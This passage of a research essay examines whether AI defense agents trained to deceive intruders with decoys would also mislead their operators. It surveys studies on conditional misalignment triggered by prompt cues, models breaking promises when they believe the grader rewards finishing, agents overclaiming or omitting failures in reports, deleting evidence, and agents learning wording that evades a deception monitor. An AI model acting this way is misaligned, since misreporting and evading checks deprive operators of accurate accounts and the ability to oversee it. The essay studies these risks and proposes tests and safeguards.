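(These numbers are invented, but Wichers and colleagues estimated *k* for 32 combinations of traits and training prompts in a toy experiment and found it consistently close to 1.)

Permission therefore has opposite effects depending on when the model gets it. Permission in the current prompt makes the model lie more, from 10 to 80 percent in the example, while permission during training makes it lie less later, when nobody has given permission (19 percent instead of 90). The two effects are connected because a request must already produce the behavior before it can reduce what training changes. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training also tended to prevent more of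 it afterward, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five tests. In the fifth, the model did not follow the requests before training, so the comparison was uninformative.

The table also shows that the technique doesn't remove the behavior. The model in the last row lies 90 percent of the time when the request is present. That would be a defect in most products, but a honeypot developer wants it, provided that nothing except the request triggers the lying.

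### How well it works

In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, but wanted it to learn only one of the two habits. When the training prompt stated that the model always responds in Spanish, the model later wrote English in capitals 75 percent of the time. When the prompt stated that it always speaks in capitals, it later wrote ordinary Spanish 96 percent of the time. With neither statement in the training prompt, those figures were 2 and 0 percent. However, the test prompt asked for concise answers, and when Tan and colleagues dropped that request, the 75 percent figure fell to 35 percent.

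In later experiments on emergent misalignment, adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by three datasets, including the insecure code and the unpopular tastes. The models still wrote insecure code when the sentence was absent. A defense agent trained this way might similarly keep its skill with decoys without becoming a worse assistant. However, it might also keep deceiving anyone who typed commands to it, whether or not it had permission to deceive.

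Another effective prompt is closer to what a defense developer might write. It told the model that its code often has subtle errors but it is helpful, honest and harmless outside of code. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the errors didn't help. So, at least on the standard questions, permission can work when it names the behavior and limits where it applies.

Wichers and colleagues tested four other problems: code written only to pass a visible test, reliance on a misleading shortcut in rating restaurant reviews, agreement with a user's wrong answers, and abusive replies on Reddit. In all four, suitable prompts reduced the unwanted behavior without much loss of the skill the training was meant to teach.

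But the wording mattered in ways that would be hard to predict. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later, while an instruction to "respond as if" it was correct had a much smaller effect. Prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less afterward, but it still agreed with their mistakes. By analogy, permission to invent files might not cover other habits that decoy training rewards, such as leaving out information.

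Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, so neither tested RL, which a developer would need to reward a honeypot for keeping intruders busy. The best evidence about RL is indirect. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent by using inoculation prompting in a realistic RL set-up where the unwanted behavior was cheating on tasks.

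### Cues that bring the behavior back

Standard questions can miss the misalignment that remains. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight questions both in the usual way and with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction resembles the programming examples but contains no harmful request. When 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the usual questions and 22.3 percent of the time with the template.

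They call this conditional misalignment. When the cue is present, the bad behavior is as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment, so a model with a template to fill in may give an alarming answer about something that has nothing to do with code. They found similar patterns with other data and other cues:

| Training | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
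| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python template | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Python template | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | "Fishing trip" instead of "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Python template | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A request for class materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |

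The last row comes closest to authorized deception. It uses the same teaching examples that had seemed harmless in the original study of emergent misalignment. The test prompt described the questions as preparation for a class and stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. The effect seems to vary between models, because GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time with the same training and the same kind of prompt. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the class setting, so that setting alone wasn't responsible for the effect.

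The helpful conversations in the fourth row greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A developer could reasonably tolerate a rate of 0.41 percent for some uses, but for incident reports, one serious omission in 250 might be too many.

An inoculation prompt can become a cue for the behavior it was meant to suppress, and so can sentences that resemble it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31 percent of tests that used the formatting of the 90 questions. When the researchers trained with a prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, most of the trained models identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1 percent of tests. But when the researchers included that prompt in the tests,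 the rate was almost 100 percent. It also rose substantially when they told the model *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

An instruction that means the opposite of the training prompt can still trigger the trained behavior because the two share so many words. An operator who writes "never deceive me" into an agent's instructions to make it safer could therefore trigger deception. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers when the test prompt described them as truth-seeking or honest.

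These results were erratic. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90 percent of the time, although they differed only in the random seed used for training. With a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century might have, far fewer instructions made the models claim to be Hitler, and those that did were worded very similarly to the inoculation prompt.

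### Permission to tell obvious lies

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models to lie with permission, which is much closer to using decoys than training on insecure code or Nazi biography is. They built a set of 6,000 trivia questions with confident, plainly wrong answers. The training prompt described a model that gives obviously incorrect answers to trivia and handles everything else truthfully and helpfully. This is about as clear as a limit can be, and a defense developer might write a similar prompt telling an agent to mislead intruders and be truthful with everyone else.

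The limit held only partly. GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers written by another model, Qwen3-32B. When the researchers then put the same prompt before the eight questions, 21.6 percent of the answers were misaligned, even though the questions aren't trivia and the prompt asked for truthful answers outside trivia.

Two changes reduced the spread. The first was training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had written itself. This "on-policy" data should require less change because the model is already inclined to write that way. The rate fell to 11.6 percent, and misalignment disappeared under two similar prompts, including one about giving the *right* answers to trivia. On-policy data also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

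The other change was to add written reasoning to the training examples that gave a reason for each lie, for instance that the user wants an incorrect answer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this lowered the misalignment rate under the training prompt from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. However, the rate still fell to 6.3 percent when the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only the empty markers around it, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the stated reasons.

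Both changes are encouraging for defense agents, because RL is normally on-policy and many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. But Dubiński and colleagues didn't test full RL. Their questions also involved no operator, so a misaligned answer in these experiments isn't the same as a false report.

### Teaching the boundary earlier

If ordinary words make unreliable boundaries, developers could try a word that appears nowhere else. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a model a new vocabulary item to mark a "quarantine" mode. Before the usual assistant training, they trained the model on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of invented documents. These described AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode for research purposes and behave well everywhere else. They later trained the model to give risky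 medical, financial and sporting advice, always with the marker in the prompt, and tested it without the marker.

This reduced risky advice to 21 percent, from 49 percent in a model that had the same fine-tuning but no training on the documents, and reduced broader misalignment from 41 to 17 percent. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which requires far fewer resources, did better on risky advice and about as well on broader misalignment. The results of training on the documents were also hard to reproduce at other scales. The method worked on a model with 120 billion parameters, wasn't consistently effective on one with 30 billion, and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. Training on six times as many documents made the 120-billion model worse.

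The boundary leaked as well. O'Brien and colleagues tried test prompts that told the model it was in some other mode, using ordinary English words and not the new marker:

| Test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

With the English word "quarantine", the model behaved about as badly as if it had never read the documents. An invented marker has no prior associations, but the documents must explain it in ordinary language, and the model apparently learned to associate the behavior with that language too.

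O'Brien and colleagues also used RL to reward models for dangerous advice. Without protection, misalignment rose almost to its maximum. With the broadest set of documents, it stayed near the minimum in every training run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. This is the strongest result for the documents, and it comes from the kind of training that would teach a language model to keep intruders busy. But when they also rewarded the model for following formatting rules, the model trained on the documents gave more misaligned answers to test questions that came with similar rules, whereas the model with inoculation prompting barely changed.

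### Attack indicators in an incident report

None of these experiments involved a decoy, so applying them to defense agents is an inference. The main reason for concern is that writing an incident report resembles the sessions in which an agent would have learned to deceive.

To report the payroll incident described earlier, a language-model agent would have to read the attacker's commands, the addresses he came from, the file names, and whatever false output the decoy gave him. During decoy training, the same sorts of text would have surrounded every rewarded lie. The request for a report might share more words with those sessions than a question about a fishing trip shares with a poisoned fish recipe. The report might also mention that the agent quarantined a machine or ran a suspicious file in a sandbox, since these are everyday terms in network defense. (In O'Brien and colleagues' tests,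 the prompt put the model itself in a quarantine or sandbox mode. A passing mention in a log could well have less effect.)

If the worry is right, such an agent would look honest in most tests. It could answer questions about office work as truthfully as a copy without decoy training and still give misleading reports on intrusions. Good behavior on unrelated tasks is therefore weaker evidence that training hasn't changed the agent's self-image, and researchers would need to test the agent with prompts that contain signs of an attack.

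The percentages above may overstate the risk, because most of them come from training on conduct more harmful than decoys. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well the more strongly a model already associates the behavior with malice, and models should associate decoys with malice less than they do insecure code given to an unsuspecting user. An operator's request would also contain its own cues toward honesty. However, decoy training rewards deception itself, and writing a misleading report is closer to deploying a decoy than giving dangerous medical advice is to writing insecure code.

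The experiments also suggest that honest training would help more if it included the cue associated with the bad behavior. In the mixtures that Dubiński and colleagues tested, the good examples lacked that cue, since the safe recipes contained no fish and the helpful conversations weren't in the programming format. Suppose a training set has 10,000 sessions that contain attack logs, and all of them reward deception. An attack log then predicts deception perfectly, and adding 100,000 honest conversations about cooking wouldn't change that. Adding even 1,000 accurate incident reports that contain attack logs would, because the model would have to find some other difference between the sessions, such as who is asking. MacDiarmid and colleagues' work at Anthropic also supports this. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts in that work removed the misalignment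 from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

Developers should also keep the permission to deceive out of the operator's session. They could easily give an agent one set of standing instructions for all its work, including a sentence that allows it to mislead intruders. The agent would then have that sentence in its context whenever it addressed its operator, including in every incident report. A model trained to lie under that sentence would be receiving the strongest of these cues each time.

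## Whether a defense agent would have occasion and reason to mislead its operator

An agent has occasion to mislead its operator when it has information on record that the operator can't easily see. Unless its default character has changed, it also needs a reason, which is a reward that a false account would increase. An agent could have such occasions when writing incident reports, and language models already write some of them. One participant interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described testing a model that drafts report text, and later said their security operations center was using it in production. Whether an agent has a reason to mislead depends on how developers score it. Recent experiments suggest that scoring can distort what a model reports even if the model has never placed a decoy.

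### From the first alert to the morning report

The payroll incident described earlier offers at least four occasions once we fill in the rest of the night:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:00 | A login on the payroll server sets off an alert |
| 02:03 | The agent tries to remove the attacker and fails, because he already has root access |
| 02:05 | The attacker copies forty files |
| 02:09 | The agent starts a decoy database, and the attacker moves on to it |
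| 02:20 | The agent cuts the connection |
| 02:40 | Someone logged in as the operator, from an unfamiliar address, asks for a list of decoys |
| 07:30 | The operator reads the agent's report |

An agent could first mislead its operator by leaving a decoy out of a report. The omission is an honest error if the agent left the decoy out because the decoy software never confirmed that it had started, and authorized secrecy if the operator told the agent to keep decoys out of widely read reports. But the agent would have a reason to hide decoys if it earned a point for every minute an intruder spent on one and operators tended to shut down the decoys they knew about. An agent that omitted decoys mainly when doing so protected its reward would be misreporting.

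The report might also describe the breach as contained because the agent cut the connection, even though the attacker may still have a working password. An agent could easily make this claim by mistake if it had no evidence against it. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten compromised machines, and no model found and fixed everything on even one of them. The models reliably found problems that alerts had exposed but struggled with intrusions that had set off no alert. However, the claim is misreporting if the agent's own logs show the password in use again at 03:10. A reward for closing incidents quickly would favor such misreporting, which can't be authorized secrecy because an operator who believes the breach is over will stop looking.

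*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident that falls between error and misreporting. An AI agent acting as team lead isolated the wrong machine. Another agent, acting as analyst, identified the right one and objected, but the lead refused to change the target. In the text of its final report, the analyst named the right machine and noted that containment was unconfirmed, but the report's field for the contained machine still held the wrong name. An operator who relied on a dashboard built from that field would miss the problem, even though the full report disclosed it.

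The failed removal at 02:03 is the third occasion. It helps explain how the attacker had time to copy the files, and a reward for successful actions would favor leaving it out. Agents often leave out such problems even without a known reward for it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes trials in which a planted file could run in place of a legitimate software module. In 46 of the 62 trials where the planted code ran, the agent expressed awareness of a risk at some point, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security issue. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, including one from a trial in which independent logs recorded 19 executions.

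Handing over unfinished work may make this worse. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) took away a tool that an agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, and false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. A defense agent would be in a similar position if it failed to remove an attacker and passed the server to another team. These results don't establish a motive, though. *MCAIR* (2026), which studies false reports of completion, treats them as a mismatch between the report and the record, "rather than as evidence of intentional deception". If failures were missing from an agent's reports more often than successes over many incidents, that would point to misreporting.

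The request at 02:40 is the hardest case. An intruder may have taken over the operator's account, so refusing to list the decoys is authorized secrecy if the operator set that rule and has another way to get the list. She can also tell from a refusal that something is being withheld. If the agent instead replies that there are no decoys, and the person asking is the real operator on a hotel network, it has misinformed her by contradicting its own records, even if it did so because it mistook her for an intruder.

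The way the agent is scored could make such mistakes common. Suppose it loses 10 points for revealing the decoys to an impostor and 1 point for withholding them from the real operator. Withholding then has the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of an impostor is above 1 in 11. If the developers forget the second penalty, withholding never scores worse than revealing, even when the agent is sure it is dealing with the operator. And if they penalize refusals but can't detect false denials, the agent has a reason to lie rather than refuse.

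### A red cross on a decoy

An operator may know that a decoy exists without knowing what it imitates. In their December 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, Kwik and Wiese argue that a defense agent might pass off the network it protects as belonging to the Red Cross without the operator's knowledge. The agent's goal could simply be to minimize successful attacks. It might learn from past data that attackers hit systems affiliated with the Red Cross less often, or read online that the organization has legal protection. An agent that can build a fake system resembling someone else's could use this information.

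This scenario is reasoned, not tested by experiment. The agent deceives the attacker, who holds back because he believes the network is protected. The agent tells the operator nothing false, but the operator's side would be responsible for breaking the law. Kwik and Wiese's initial reading is that the ban on misusing protected emblems applies even if the operators neither intended nor foresaw the misuse, and even if nobody was fooled.

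A report that listed "one decoy web server started" would be true but would omit the decoy's emblem, which is the fact the operator most needs. The omission would be innocent if the agent had no information that the emblem mattered, but it would be misreporting if the agent had learned that operators take such decoys down and left out the emblem for that reason. Kwik and Wiese think posing as a civilian network would probably be lawful in a purely defensive role, so the operator needs to know exactly what the decoy imitated.

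They propose further supervised training to put certain names, signs and network addresses off limits, but acknowledge that combining this with RL is technically difficult. They also point to a digital emblem that the Red Cross is testing. It relies on certificates, which they think a defense agent is extremely unlikely to fake. Neither measure would make the agent's reports more complete.

### Scoring without decoys

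An agent can have an incentive to mislead its operator even if it was never trained against attackers. Several experiments show that a model's honesty can depend strongly on which behavior it expects to be rewarded.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints (saved copies) from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 model that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made two versions of each checkpoint by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One version learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version learned the reverse. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that would let it complete a coding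 task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

This test is more relevant to operators than most of the game experiments because it includes a supervisor. A second test, on log falsification, is even closer to writing an incident report, because the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report. Again, beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

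The 9 percent figure is encouraging, but it measures the effect of a belief about rewards, and nobody rewarded the model for honesty. The documents also described dilemmas much like those in the test. The 87 percent figure was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the checkpoint was already behaving much as if only finishing the task counted. These results come from one training run, and the models OpenAI releases also receive safety training.

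Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward teaches a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a short program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can test. Or it can answer "correct", which the reward pays for without checking. Let *b* be the pay for "correct", *r* the pay for a confirmed bug, and *p* the chance that the model's evidence holds up when it tries to prove a bug. On a buggy program, bluffing always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. To a first approximation, honesty survives training if

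*pr* / *b* > 1.

Incident reports can have the same structure. It is hard to confirm that a breach is contained, but an operator can check a claim that it is still open if the agent points to the attacker's back door. Suppose developers give 1 point for a report that the breach is contained and 1 point for a confirmed report that it is still open, and the agent's evidence holds up 70 percent of the time. When the breach is still open, the honest report earns 0.7 points on average and the false one earns 1, so training favors the false report. Giving 1.6 points for a confirmed back door would raise the honest report's average to 1.12, and training would then favor the honest report.

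Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven set-ups with small models. No run above the threshold ended in near-total bluffing. Honesty generally collapsed in runs well below it, but some runs just below it recovered because practice improved the models' evidence before bluffing took over. In a logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the models' internal activity before the RL could still separate cases where the answer was true from cases where it was false, even after the models had collapsed into bluffing. The models apparently still held the information that their answers contradicted, so the bluffs weren't honest errors.

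Secrecy can also lead to deception. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) had personal agents assign work in a simulated company. Two employees had privately said they wouldn't work with a colleague, Bob, because of past harassment, but one of them had to work with him. When pressed for reasons, an agent could lie, reveal the secret, decline to explain or give in. Of the 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled people using only true statements, for example by presenting a minor consideration as the real reason.

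A strong confidentiality instruction cut the share of agents that revealed the preference from 71 to 1 percent, but it also cut the share that avoided deception from 38 to 21 percent. Adding an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf didn't reduce false claims (30 agents in 100 made them with it, 28 without). An order to keep decoys secret could similarly lead a defense agent to make false denials, unless it has a clear option to decline.

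However, these agents misled colleagues rather than the employees they represented. In one run, an agent noticed that it had posted a false claim, kept it because it was useful, and admitted this only to its own employee. Operators would want defense agents to be similarly honest with them while deceiving attackers, but one run in a single invented office is weak evidence that they would be.

### Why decoy training is hard to blame

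One false report from a decoy-trained agent is weak evidence that it learned to deceive from its work against attackers, because ordinary agents often file misleading reports too.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service. Nothing in the prompts encouraged lying, and the files fit within every model's working memory. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have covered everything or didn't disclose the gap, so about 55 percent of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that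 opened every file.

Suppose decoy training raised the rate of misleading reports from 55 to 60 in 100 and caused all 5 of the additional ones. The other 55 would have happened anyway, so the chance that decoy training caused any particular misleading report would be only 1 in 12.

The form of the deception wouldn't show whether decoy training caused it either, because the form also varies between models. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 100 runs and never left a gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in 8 runs but left the gap unmentioned in 54. A developer who adopted a new base model and added decoy training at the same time could mistake this difference for an effect of the training.

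RL itself might also change an agent's reports, whatever behavior it rewards. An agent rewarded for placing decoys has had more RL than the model it started from, and in Højmark and colleagues' tests, a model became more sensitive to its grader over a training run that had nothing to do with decoys. Attention to the grader also appears outside research checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

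### Records that the agent can't edit

Operators can protect themselves without knowing why an agent misreports. Undisclosed decoys are the easiest problem to fix. Whenever the agent starts a decoy, the software that creates it can record the time, the machine, the service imitated and a copy of whatever the decoy displays in a register that the agent can't edit. The operator would then learn about the 02:09 decoy even if the agent's report omitted it, and could spot a red cross on it.

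The register would contain nothing about the forty stolen files or about deceptions that create no new service, such as a false error message sent to an intruder. It could also contain errors, like the mislabeled decoy in the CAGE 2 code. Because it would list every trap on the network, an intruder who took over the operator's account would have good reason to look for it.

The operator can check some of the agent's reports against logs that the agent doesn't control. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found false claims of success in 3 percent of cases in a setting where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, compared with 44 to 52 percent in settings without such a process. The settings differed in other ways too, so verification may not account for the whole gap. The choice of checker also matters, because language models that judged success from the record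 of an agent's work were misled by confident wording and by long, complicated sequences of actions.

Independent logs can't expose a false claim about something no sensor recorded. The check also needs a history of events, not just the final state of a machine. In the experiments with planted code, some agents deleted or overwrote the file that would have shown the code had run. A defense agent could destroy evidence by restoring the payroll server from backup, which might be the right thing to do. Omissions are even harder to detect, because nobody has a complete list of what an intruder did. Smyth and colleagues could identify every gap because they had a complete list of the files to review.

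### A separate model for the report

Developers can also have a second model write the reports. If they never train that model on the reward for decoys, it will have no learned habit of deception that attack logs could trigger.

But if the defense agent sends the second model a summary that leaves out the failed removal, the report will probably leave it out too. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The second model should therefore read the original logs.

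A separate model would still make mistakes. Phan and colleagues cite work by Kramer and colleagues, who found that incident summaries written entirely by language models often left out key details and introduced factual errors. Summaries were more reliable when a person took part. Using a separate model removes one possible cause of misreporting, but that model is as prone to overclaiming as any other.

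### Paying for honest accounts

The remaining option is to reward accurate reports directly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, did this with a simulated seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. They measured deception by comparing how far the buyer's beliefs were from the truth before and after the conversation. Another language model estimated those beliefs.

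The measure is useful for incident reports because it accounts for omissions as well as false claims. Suppose files were stolen, but the operator thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that they were. Her belief starts 0.9 away from the truth. An accurate report brings the distance to 0, a report that doesn't mention theft leaves it at 0.9, and a convincing denial raises it to 1. The omission therefore scores almost as badly as the lie, though it would go undetected if only the report's claims were checked.

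RL on this measure reduced the seller's deception score to 0.11, from 0.49 for a comparable model with ordinary assistant training. That is a reduction of 77.6 percent, though the percentage depends partly on how the researchers rescaled the measure, which can be negative in its original form. The task score also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues don't regard this as a significant sacrifice, but a security team might if its agent became a quarter less effective. The reward also covers only the facts that developers list in advance, so an agent would lose no reward for leaving out a theft if theft weren't on the list.

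Li and colleagues studied a situation closer to the failed removal. In their role-playing test, the agent has pursued an improper goal or made a mistake that only it knows about, and the user asks what happened. During training, a second model, called the monitor, reads the full record and accuses the agent of specific deceptions. A third model checks that the evidence exists and supports the accusation. If the accusation holds up, the agent loses more reward than the deception could have earned. The monitor is trained alongside the agent, so it can adapt to new evasions.

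| Model | Deception before training | With a fixed monitor | With a monitor that also trains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% | 86.7% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.9% | 80.0% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 80.1% | 7.2% |

Li and colleagues found that a fixed monitor did little to reduce deception, and that Qwen3-8B deceived more often after training than before. Deception fell at first, then rose sharply as the agents found wording that the monitor missed and training reinforced it. A developer who stopped measuring early could have concluded that the monitor worked.

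In cyber defense, the penalty would have to apply only to what the agent tells its operator, because the full record also includes the agent's authorized deception of attackers.

Developers can also set the reward for admitting failure too high. When Bottman and Oblomkov set *pr*/*b* to 3, two code models labeled about half of all correct programs as buggy. A defense agent with a similarly high reward might report breaches that never happened, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

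Even a well-chosen reward may train an agent to be honest only when it expects to be checked. Højmark and colleagues' late checkpoint mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke it when it believed otherwise. An agent like that could report accurately throughout training, then leave out the failed removal on a night when nothing suggested that anyone would compare its report with the logs. Operators could keep auditing a random share of reports after deployment, including reports of quiet nights.

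## An experiment that could decide between the views

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have trained a defense agent to use decoys and then measured whether it reported honestly to its operators. Several studies have trained such agents, and most of the tools for measuring their honesty already exist, so a direct test looks feasible.

### The nearest studies

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closest. The researchers ran a simulated attacker, and a larger model proposed several pieces of fake content for each of the attacker's commands. They simulated the attacker's next moves after each proposal and kept the one that most often held the attacker in the decoy. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the 24,807 winning choices. This is very nearly trained deception in the full sense, because the training favored false content that had worked on an attacker, although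 the method was supervised fine-tuning and not RL.

Wang and colleagues also ran the original Qwen3-4B in the same system. One attacking model broke into three of 15 web applications defended by the original and none of those defended by the fine-tuned version. So a matched pair of models already exists, but every measurement concerns attackers, and nobody asked either model to tell an operator what had happened. An easy pilot study would be to ask both models for that report.

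The cyber-defense agents in the following three papers do not write reports. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained small policies with and without a decoy action, 25 times in each setting. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), the defender can only deploy a decoy, remove one or do nothing. Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, trained a defender that can start honeypots on a small network running real software.

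The experiments on narrow misconduct can't show whether agents trained to deceive attackers would also deceive their operators. Liu and colleagues caution that their results on dishonesty come from mathematics, coding and medicine, and may not apply to other specialized fields or to large-scale reinforcement learning.

### A proposed test

Nobody has run the experiment proposed here. Researchers would train two groups of language-model defenders in a simulator like CAGE 4. Both groups would start from the same model and get the same amount of training on the same simulated networks. One group could start decoys and would earn a small reward whenever an attacker wasted an exploit on one. The other group would have no decoy action. The reward matters because an agent facing only the usual penalties might learn to manage without decoys, as the winner of CAGE 2 largely did.

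Castro and colleagues have released software that could connect the models to the simulator. It turns each observation into text, and the model returns an action and a reason for it. Castro and colleagues used existing models without further training, so researchers running this experiment would have to add the training.

In CAGE 4, an agent starting a decoy chooses only the machine, and the simulator picks the fake service at random. Because the model never writes anything false, this training may involve too little deception to affect its reports. A stronger version of the experiment would also have the model write the files inside the decoy. It should also include a third group trained with the option to install an openly labeled alarm, which alerts the defender but fools no one. If the decoy group misreported more than the alarm group, having an extra action couldn't by itself explain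 the difference.

After each episode, a simulated operator would ask for an incident report with fixed fields: which machines the attacker reached, which defensive actions failed, which decoys are running, and whether the attacker is still present. A program could then score every answer. It could score omissions too, because a simulator, unlike a real network, can supply a complete list of what the attacker did.

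### Telling error from misreporting

Scoring requires a record of what happened and a record of what the agent observed. CAGE 4's standard log isn't enough, because *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that it leaves out the true state of the network. The paper also found that when an order reaches an agent still busy with an earlier action, the simulator silently drops the order and logs the agent as sleeping.

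Agents could make many false reports without intending to deceive, because they may not know that an order was dropped. Restoring a machine takes five time steps, and an agent that orders another restoration during that time gets no error message. When Rice and colleagues had an outside rule send restore orders to two well-known trained defenders without checking whether they were busy, only 60.5 percent of the orders took effect with one defender and 35.8 percent with the other. Castro and colleagues left the Sleep action out of their prompt, so their models had no instruction for waiting. The new test should include that action and show the agent when an order has been dropped.

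Bates and colleagues describe another blind spot. An attacker can take over a machine and lose it again within a single time step, so the agent never observes the break-in. Leaving it out of a report would then be an honest error.

| What happened | What the agent observed | What it reported | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The simulator dropped a restore order | No sign of the drop | "Server restored" | Honest error |
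| An attempt to remove the attacker failed | A failure message | "Attacker removed" | Possible misreporting |
| An attempt to remove the attacker failed | A failure message | Nothing about the attempt | Possible misreporting by omission |
| A user set off a false alarm | An alert | "No alerts" | Possible misreporting, though there was no attack |

The last three count only as possible misreporting, because a language model can misread its own records. Castro and colleagues' models, for example, sometimes attributed a message to the wrong teammate. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that labeling a statement as strategic deception requires claims about what the model believed and wanted, which are hard to establish. They recommend putting the model in closely related situations and seeing what changes.

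The researchers could give a second copy of the agent the same records and ask it a plain question, such as whether the removal at step 212 succeeded. If the copy usually answered correctly but the original agent had reported the opposite, misreading the records would be a poor explanation for the false report. The check isn't perfect, since Smith and colleagues also show that changing the prompt can alter what a model appears to believe.

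The agents should report on their own episodes and also on a fixed set of recorded incidents. In their own episodes, decoy-trained agents will have more decoys to mention than the other agents, and perhaps fewer break-ins to hide. Having every agent report on the same recorded incidents removes that difference.

### Three things to vary

The researchers would first vary whether the training prompts authorize the deception. Half of the decoy-trained models would see a statement that anyone who touches a decoy is an intruder and that the network's owner approves of misleading intruders. The other half would train on the same task without the statement. Comparing the two halves would test whether training changes a model's self-image. Neither half would see the statement when writing reports, because the statement could trigger deception.

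The experimenters would then vary the attack cues in the request for a report, which requires no extra training. Each model would report on the same events twice, once from raw logs full of attackers' commands and once from neutral codes such as "event type 4 on machine 12". If misreporting rose only with the raw logs, the change in self-image would depend on the attack cues.

The last variation is whether the operator's response affects the reward. In half of the training runs, a simulated operator would read the reports and could override the agent, which would lose one point each time. In the other half, nobody would read them. The comparison would test the effect of an incentive to mislead the operator. Liu and colleagues found that models became consistently less honest when they trained on conversations that biased users had preferred.

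The researchers could also use the models trained without an operator to check whether training produced policy B, which misleads anyone whose beliefs affect its reward. At test time, they would tell these models that an operator might override them and that an override would lower their score. A model following policy B would then begin to misreport.

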